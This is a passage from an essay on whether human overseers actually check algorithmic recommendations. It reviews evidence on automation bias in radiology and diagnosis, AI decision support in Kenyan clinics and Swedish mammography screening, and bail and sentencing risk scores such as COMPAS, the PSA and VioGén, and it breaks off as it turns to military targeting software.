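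Sentencing is harder to assess because there may be no right answer, and no later event can show that a burglar deserved three years instead of two. Researchers could still measure a recommendation's influence by giving judges identical case files with a recommendation of either two or four years, chosen at random. If the average sentences differed by 18 months, the recommendation would have moved sentences by 75 per cent of the two-year gap. The trial of analysts working with Claude Code measured influence similarly. A large effect would suggest that the software is setting sentences, but it would not suggest that those sentences are unjust.

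An auditor can also plant details that are wrong under any theory of punishment, such as another person's conviction in the defendant's record or a recommended term above the legal maximum. A judge who misses them probably hasn't checked the basis of the recommendation. Catching them shows care with the facts, but it doesn't show good judgment about the sentence.

### Testing compliance with oversight duties

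Regulators will have to choose among these methods when they enforce Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe options ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. It takes little effort, but reviewer A could satisfy every item while making the decisions worse. An experiment would measure whether overseers notice and correct the system's errors while monitoring it for a set period.

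Experiments require specialist staff, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They add that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so some duties lack a clear standard to test against. A regulator could at least ask for *c* and *f* wherever right answers exist, and for evidence of influence elsewhere.

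According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), until Article 14 takes effect, whether the human fallback is real will be "settled, if at all, by contract". A hospital buying sepsis software could require the vendor by contract to support planted-error tests and to report the software's error rate after every update. Without that rate, the hospital would not know whether its doctors had passed the break-even point, even if it measured their performance perfectly.

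## Doctors using diagnostic AI

Medicine offers better evidence on deference to AI than courts or armies do, because later tests or a panel of specialists can often show what the right answer was. Doctors accept many of the errors that experimenters plant in an AI's advice, though they also ignore a lot of good advice in working clinics.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each scan, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

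| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the two rates by the test's mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. Only the very experienced radiologists beat that, by about one point. Scores were this low partly because all three groups also rejected 18 to 20 per cent of the right suggestions.

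Real screening software is wrong far less than 30 per cent of the time, and no patient's care depended on these answers, so the figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes at work. The radiologists also never graded the scans without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how they would have done alone.

Experience gave more protection against misleading AI estimates in a recent experiment with 20 radiology residents. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave them written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was accurate and 45.3 per cent when it was misleading. In the cancer cases, the junior residents' accuracy fell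 from 92 to 48 per cent. Senior residents' overall accuracy hardly changed (90.7 and 89.3 per cent). But the misleading estimates typically differed from the accurate ones by 41 percentage points, and a trained reader may easily spot an error that large.

Radiologists can also make mistakes when the software marks nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

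Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be how doctors treat any advice when they are unsure.

### Planted errors in written cases

In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist in Lahore, and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI,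 according to NEJM Clinician. The group with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Those 14 points are the gap between flawed advice and good advice. Qazi, in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians, but the trial had no unassisted group. To see why this matters, let *g* be the points that a right recommendation adds to an unassisted doctor's score, *h* the points that a wrong one takes away, and *e* the share of recommendations that are wrong. The average effect of having the AI is then:

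(1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h* = *g* − *e* × (*g* + *h*)

Both groups had right recommendations for three of the cases. If the whole gap arose on the other three, it was about 28 points on those cases. That gap is the sum of *g*, the points right advice adds, and *h*, the points wrong advice takes away. The AI therefore helps on average only if its error rate, *e*, is below *g*/28. If right advice adds 14 points, the AI could be wrong half the time before it did net harm. If it adds only 2 points, the limit is about 7 per cent. The trial measured only the sum of *g* and *h*, so it shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would be better off with no AI. It also can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken the course.

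Trials with an unassisted group measure the net effect of AI directly, and their results differ widely. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, their median score was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians who had taken AI training, and Qazi reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points.

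A Spanish simulation also measured how often doctors would have made the AI's mistakes without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the AI's suggestions on screen and 62.3 per cent without them. The AI also ran during the unassisted consultations, but the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't. Most of the apparent deference may therefore have been doctors and software making the same mistake on hard cases. The 17-point difference was not statistically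 significant. One author works for the company that makes the software, and the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which makes the AI's benefit look larger.

Doctors do better when they are warned which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested 72 physicians trained in AI on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which included three planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because the signal came from other language models, it would be of little use where all the models make the same mistake.

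### Advice in working clinics

The largest body of evidence from real consultations comes from Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o and returns comments. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations from 2024. The reviewers judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful. The officers fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42 and did not adopt the other 48, an error-catch rate of 42 per cent. But about a third of the 115 responses left out a critical diagnosis, and an officer could be counted as adopting an omission without having been influenced by the AI. In 118 consultations, the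 tool helped reduce a risk in the officer's original notes. Follow-up found no patient whom the harmful advice had injured.

A later version checked the notes automatically and raised a red alert for serious problems. The same team tested it in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 responses with red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. Even if those 232 included every neutral and unsafe response, at least 150 were good. If all errors counted equally, rejecting those 150 would outweigh the benefit of catching all 42 unsafe responses.

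The officers may sometimes have had unrecorded reasons for refusing the advice, but the experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions on whether to follow it unjustified. This looks more like alert fatigue than automation bias. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan, yet 2.2 per cent of their patients had treatment failures within 14 days, compared with 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly lower with the tool, but not significantly. An earlier, non-randomised study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Improvements in recorded decisions may make little difference to patients who would mostly recover anyway, though they can matter a great deal in a rare case. One clinician told Michigan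 Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose serious condition a specialist later confirmed.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before they see a specialist. The trial randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals, about two-thirds of whom used the chatbot before seeing one of 111 specialists. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each of the chatbot's reports, and consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter for patients who used it by themselves. A classifier did hardly better than chance at distinguishing notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who hadn't, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the AI's assessments. That is reassuring about the diagnosis,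 but the chatbot chose many of the questions, and a specialist with three minutes for a consultation may not ask a question it left out.

### Software that decides how many radiologists look

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence that AI can improve a medical service, and it delegated one step to software outright. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how a program called Transpara scored each scan in the AI group and assigned the readers:

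| Risk score | Share of scans | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | About 20% | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |

For about nine women in ten, the software had therefore decided that no second radiologist would routinely look at the scan, and nobody signed off on that decision. The single reader could refer a difficult scan to a joint meeting, but a reader who saw nothing wrong had no reason to. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for more tests. But for the 1 per cent of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive, so their role in those cases was close to a veto.

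Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the other group 83,231. Sánchez reports that across all 105,934 randomised women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the final results, which cover cancers found within about two years of a clear screening result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

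The trial's safety standard allowed at most 20 per cent more of these cancers with AI. The AI met it, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI found a significantly larger share of all the cancers (80.5 per cent against 73.8), with no more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers it found might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the recall instruction together, at one reading centre where most of the radiologists were experienced, so it can't show how well radiologists resisted a wrong score.

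Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, and an update to the AI can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers detected by screening, and a newer version to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rules, which assign a second reader only to cases with the top score, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from about 13 to 6.5 per cent. This update would help, but a worse one could just as quietly take second readers away from women with cancer.

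### When the model does better alone

In Goh's trial, GPT-4 had a median score of 92 per cent when it worked on the cases alone, compared with 76 per cent for the doctors who could consult it. On the trial's six cases, requiring a doctor to decide would have made the answers worse. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across many tasks. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

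Someone had already gathered and written down the facts of those cases, which is much of a doctor's work. Doctors can also catch a model's errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of responses from the model AMIE. They caught most of the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall.

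In breast screening, the second radiologist may add little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, includes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which compared several arrangements with the usual two radiologists. One radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Neither did significantly worse. A health service that requires a human reader for every scan could still defend the rule on grounds such as accountability, but it would need evidence that the reader improves the results enough to justify the work.

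A human who must make the decision can also form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In ScreenTrustCAD the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score could send a scan to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In Nairobi the clinical officer writes first and the software comments afterwards. In both cases, clinicians judge the case before the software can influence them. Goh's doctors may not have done so, because they could consult GPT-4 at any point.

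### Skill without the software

There is some evidence that doctors who use AI lose skill at working without it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. In colonoscopy, software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients with this help and 40.4 per cent without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without the software, before and after their centres introduced it. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

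The doctors may have come to rely on the prompts. But the study wasn't randomized, and patients who had unassisted colonoscopies after the software arrived may have differed from those who had them before. The study also can't show whether the decline lasted. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill among doctors, so the result is a warning, but it needs to be replicated.

People with less training often gain the most from AI. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study on strokes, AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60.0 to 84.6 per cent among doctors who were not stroke specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students in which 77.5 per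 cent of leading diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4 per cent without one. Hospitals therefore have the strongest reason to give AI to people with less training, who were the worst at resisting its errors in the mammography experiments. These people also have the most to learn, and using AI will give them less practice at working without it.

### Where support becomes delegation on the ward

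In these studies, a clinician's ability to test the advice is a better indication of whether the decision was delegated than the clinician's signature. A misleading risk estimate changed many junior residents' decisions but few senior residents' decisions, although both groups had the same authority to reject it.

The form of the advice probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy because a doctor can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. American device law relies on a doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation. If the explanation is right, that ability offers little protection when the review takes as long as the diagnosis.

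Delegation is hardest to see when the software raises no alert. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors may have recognised many of the missed patients anyway, but the British screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that their software left unmarked. In MASAI, the researchers openly delegated to software the choice of how many radiologists read each scan. They then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A hospital could run a similar check on its sepsis software by reviewing a random sample of the patients it never flagged.

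## Judges, police and risk scores

Courts cannot check whether the people they detained would have been safe to release, but researchers have found ways to study how judges use software. American judges often overrule risk scores, and in the city where economists measured the results, most judges did so badly. Prison staff in Catalonia and police officers across Spain hardly ever overrule theirs, although all these scores are legally only advice.

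### How points become "high risk"

Many criminal risk scores are simple sums. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe one that a large mid-Atlantic American city uses for bail. Its designers looked for facts that were associated with missed court dates or new arrests among past defendants, such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, and gave each fact some points. The totals can reach 73 for missing court and 30 for a new arrest. The program converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. The judge sees the two scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. A 6 for new arrests always leads to a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16 per cent of cases.

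The cut-off for "high risk" is a policy choice, and the judge usually has no part in it. Kentucky's checklist, in use from 2011 to 2013, had a maximum of 24 points. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officers who briefed judges by telephone passed on the level but not the total, so a judge could not tell a 13 from a 6. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows that this covered 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent. Recommending it only below 4 points, instead of below 14, would have matched what judges were already doing, and the statistics behind the checklist were equally compatible with either cut-off.

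Other places set their risk thresholds differently. Virginia's legislature started with a quota in 1994, when it asked for a tool to help divert a quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other punishments. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Wisconsin, ranks people from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. Its makers call scores of 8 and above "high", which means rated riskier than about 70 per cent of that group, however often its members reoffend. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, converts age and eight facts about criminal history into scores using the same method everywhere. Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the scores into advice, so identical defendants can get different recommendations in different counties.

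Even with a sensible cut-off, a risk score is not enough to advise a judge on bail. It estimates what people will do if released without conditions, but a judge also needs to know what cash bail would change, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score*. Two defendants might each have a 30 per cent chance of rearrest. Bail could prevent one from offending but make the other more likely to offend by causing them to lose a job.

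### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether anyone went to prison or for how long. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

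Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his objections in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He first objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report and argue that the score was wrong. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders instead of him. The court held that his sentence was still individual because the score was one factor among several. His third objection was that the score took his sex into account. The court said that this made the predictions more accurate, and that he had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

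The court did set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
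- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

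The limits are hard to apply consistently. The court let judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but this means that a high score helps to send other offenders there. Courts also rely largely on the judge's word about whether a score was determinative. Loomis's judge said afterwards that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the court accepted this. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But people are bad at recognising this kind of influence on themselves, as Anthropic's trial with professional analysts showed. The compulsory warnings also resemble the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight simulator, which did not reduce errors.

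Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This distinction is very close to the one between decision support and delegated decision, but an appeal court cannot tell from the verb a judge uses which of the two happened. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She added that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked, and that the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief. Her rule would have taken more of judges' time but left some evidence of whether they had thought about the score.

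### How often judges disagree

Kentucky's 2011 law was a large test of whether judges follow risk scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and that judges gradually moved back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

Albright's figures suggest that after the law, judges still refused the recommended release to roughly 47 per cent or more of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, at most 36 per cent of these defendants were released without money bail (32 ÷ 90). The law raised that rate by about half, which would bring it to at most 53 per cent. Judges had to give a reason for refusing, but a few words to the officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

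The recommendation itself still affected judges' decisions. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the law added advice on how to respond to it. Albright compared cases on either side of the 14-point cut-off before and after the change, and allowed for the roughly one case in five in which judges had not been using the levels. Albright estimates that the advice alone made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new from their scores. Albright suggests that the advice made judges more willing to be lenient because they could share the blame if someone released on the state's recommendation offended. The results are also consistent with judges simply doing what the legislature asked.

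In a 2019 paper on the same reform, Albright found that judges were more likely to set aside lenient advice for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in initial bail decisions. Stevenson looked at who was in jail before trial and found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for regional trends. The two measured different outcomes, so both could be right. Albright's finding should still worry anyone who expects human discretion to correct a biased score, since here the discretion added a disparity.

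In Virginia, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, whose youth raises their scores. Judges have long treated young people as less blameworthy, so many of these departures from the scores reflected a different aim rather than a different prediction. A bail judge is supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentencing judge may also consider what the offender deserves, which risk scores don't measure.

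### Whether overruling the score helps

Bail decisions are easier to assess because they have a narrower purpose. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 18 per cent of recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain. But they still took the advice into account. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points as the score for new arrests went from 5 to 6 and the recommendation switched to detention.

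To evaluate the overrides, the researchers needed to know how detained people would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The defendants whom lenient judges released therefore give an idea of how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared that judge's choices with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. This prevents a judge from looking worse merely for being more lenient.

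On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it. These 10 per cent were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

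Most of these judges were independent of the software and would have failed the break-even test for a useful reviewer. Letting only the best tenth of them overrule the score might work, but a court would struggle to identify those judges from its ordinary statistics, because stronger and weaker judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants.

### The Dane County trial

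A randomised trial can show whether seeing a score changes decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first field trial of its kind. For 30 months from 2017, judges received the PSA in only some cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) says the assignment was "essentially randomized" because a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. With or without the PSA, judges had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

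Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, an interim sample of about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. They also calculated the PSA's advice in the cases where the judge did not see it:

| | Judge not shown the score (943 cases) | Judge shown the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge released, score advised cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
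| Judge set cash bail, score advised release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who had not seen the advice made the decision it recommended in 70 per cent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to about 75 per cent. An auditor without the 70 per cent baseline might have mistaken 75 per cent agreement for deference. Judges who saw the advice rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

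The researchers found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. They also wanted to know how accurate the score would have been by itself, although it never decided a case. In the first column, the score and the judge disagreed about two groups of people. The judge released 195 people against the score's advice, so court records show how they behaved. If 39 of them missed court, the score was right about those 39 and wrong about the other 156, which gives it 117 more errors than the judge. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people whom the score would have released, and nobody knows what they would have done without bail. The score's 117 extra errors would fall to 28 if all 89 would have come to court, and rise to 206 if none would have.

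The actual analysis worked on the same principle, but used both groups of cases to narrow the limits. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. For violent offences, it would also have led to significantly more errors overall. For missed court dates, the data clearly favoured judges only if unnecessary cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. But the data never clearly favoured the score at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

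The Dane County analysis tested something different from the study by Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm beat most judges, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova's team let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested how well it ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis tested the score together with the county's rules for turning it into advice, and those rules recommended cash bail more often than judges set it. A score can rank people well and still lead to bad advice if the cut-off is in the wrong place. The Dane County judges may also have known more about each defendant, since the judges in Angelova's study usually decided from a written report before the hearing.

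A later trial of the PSA in four Utah counties found that judges were much harsher than the score, whereas the Dane County judges had been more lenient than it. The Utah judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The score advised release in about two-thirds of the cases that Imai and colleagues analysed. When it advised release, judges who had not seen the advice set cash bail in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 72 per cent for judges who had seen it. Whether showing the score improved matters depends partly on how much one objects to unnecessary bail.

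The effect of a score also depends on the judges in the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, and examines how their responses would change the trial's estimate. Judges in a county that adopts the PSA because of results elsewhere may respond to it quite differently.

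### Scores that officials rarely overrule

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff assess prisoners on up to 43 factors, and the software rates the risk of outcomes such as violence or reoffending as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions on temporary leave and parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from the software's result in only 3.2 per cent of cases. By comparison, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases.

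Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers could raise the level if they thought it too low. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that they accepted the software's rating about 95 per cent of the time. It described the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated low risk after she reported her husband for beating her. He killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper also reported that at least 247 women had been killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment, and that a judicial review of 98 such killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at low or negligible risk.

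The ratings could have been useful despite those deaths. Suppose 85 per cent of all the women assessed were in the two lowest categories, which accounted for 55 of the 98 deaths. The other 15 per cent would account for 43, so a woman in a higher category would have been more than four times as likely to be killed. Most of the women killed would still have been rated below the cut-off for close protection. Lowering the cut-off would protect more women but would need more police. Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in January 2025 and abolished the "negligible" level, making "low" the lowest rating.

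The high agreement rates are also weaker evidence of deference than they look. Officers answer many of the questions that produce the score, so it may already reflect their own judgment. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can answer "yes" to a doubtful question instead of overruling the result. Spain also has no counterpart to the first column of the Dane County table, so nobody knows how often officers there would have chosen the same level unaided. Police could find out, without withholding the software from anyone, by having officers record their own rating before they see VioGén's.

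### Why the same advice binds some officials and not others

Judges had usually set bail and sentences for years before the scores arrived, and had their own habits and aims. They also had other information, such as the police account of the arrest. A Spanish officer taking a complaint gets much of the relevant information by filling in VioGén's questionnaire, and may have no separate view of the case to compare with the result. These differences in experience and information are a likelier explanation than the character of judges or officers, because the decisions of Kentucky's judges also moved closer to the advice once the state attached a recommendation to a score they already knew.

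Some officials can also disagree with a score more easily than others. Judges are expected to decide independently, and in Kentucky they could override the score with a few words. Police officers answer to superiors and have limited resources, and raising a woman's risk level commits their colleagues to protecting her. The VioGén rating also leads directly to a set level of protection, whereas a judge must still turn a bail score into an order. VioGén is therefore closer to de facto delegation than the PSA is, although nobody can be certain without knowing how officers would have rated the cases unaided. If parole decisions in Catalonia routinely followed RisCanvi, they might raise the same issue as the SCHUFA ruling.

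Language models could make it harder for judges to stay independent. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts about each defendant that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. Much stronger models now exist, so the result is a poor guide to what AI could do today. But courts have already had trouble with using AI to draft rulings. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Unlike a bail score, a drafted ruling supplies the facts and the reasons,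 so a judge can't check it without going back to the file.

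## Military officers and targeting software

Like a judge given a drafted ruling, an officer who approves a strike may be relying on facts from the system that proposed the target. Officers also get less feedback than doctors. A hospital can find out within two years whether it missed a cancer, but an air force may never learn who was inside a building it destroyed, and it can keep secret whatever it does learn. The public therefore learns about targeting software mostly from accident inquiries, anonymous officers and official statements.

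### From sensor to strike

American forces divide an attack into six steps. Software can now help with all of them, but formal human approval normally comes only at the "target" and "engage" steps.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Picks out vehicles, people and buildings in images and signals | Look at what the software has picked out |
| Fix | Matches the object with existing records to suggest what and where it is | Confirm the identification |
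| Track | Follows the object across cameras and sensors | Watch for changes, such as civilians arriving |
| Target | Ranks possible targets, suggests weapons, estimates civilian harm | Analysts propose, lawyers advise, a commander approves |
| Engage | Guides the weapon | A commander or crew orders its release |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Judge what the strike did |

An attack on a moving vehicle can go through all six steps in minutes. A building may have been identified years before anyone plans a strike, and the commander then approves the strike based on an analyst's old description in a database.

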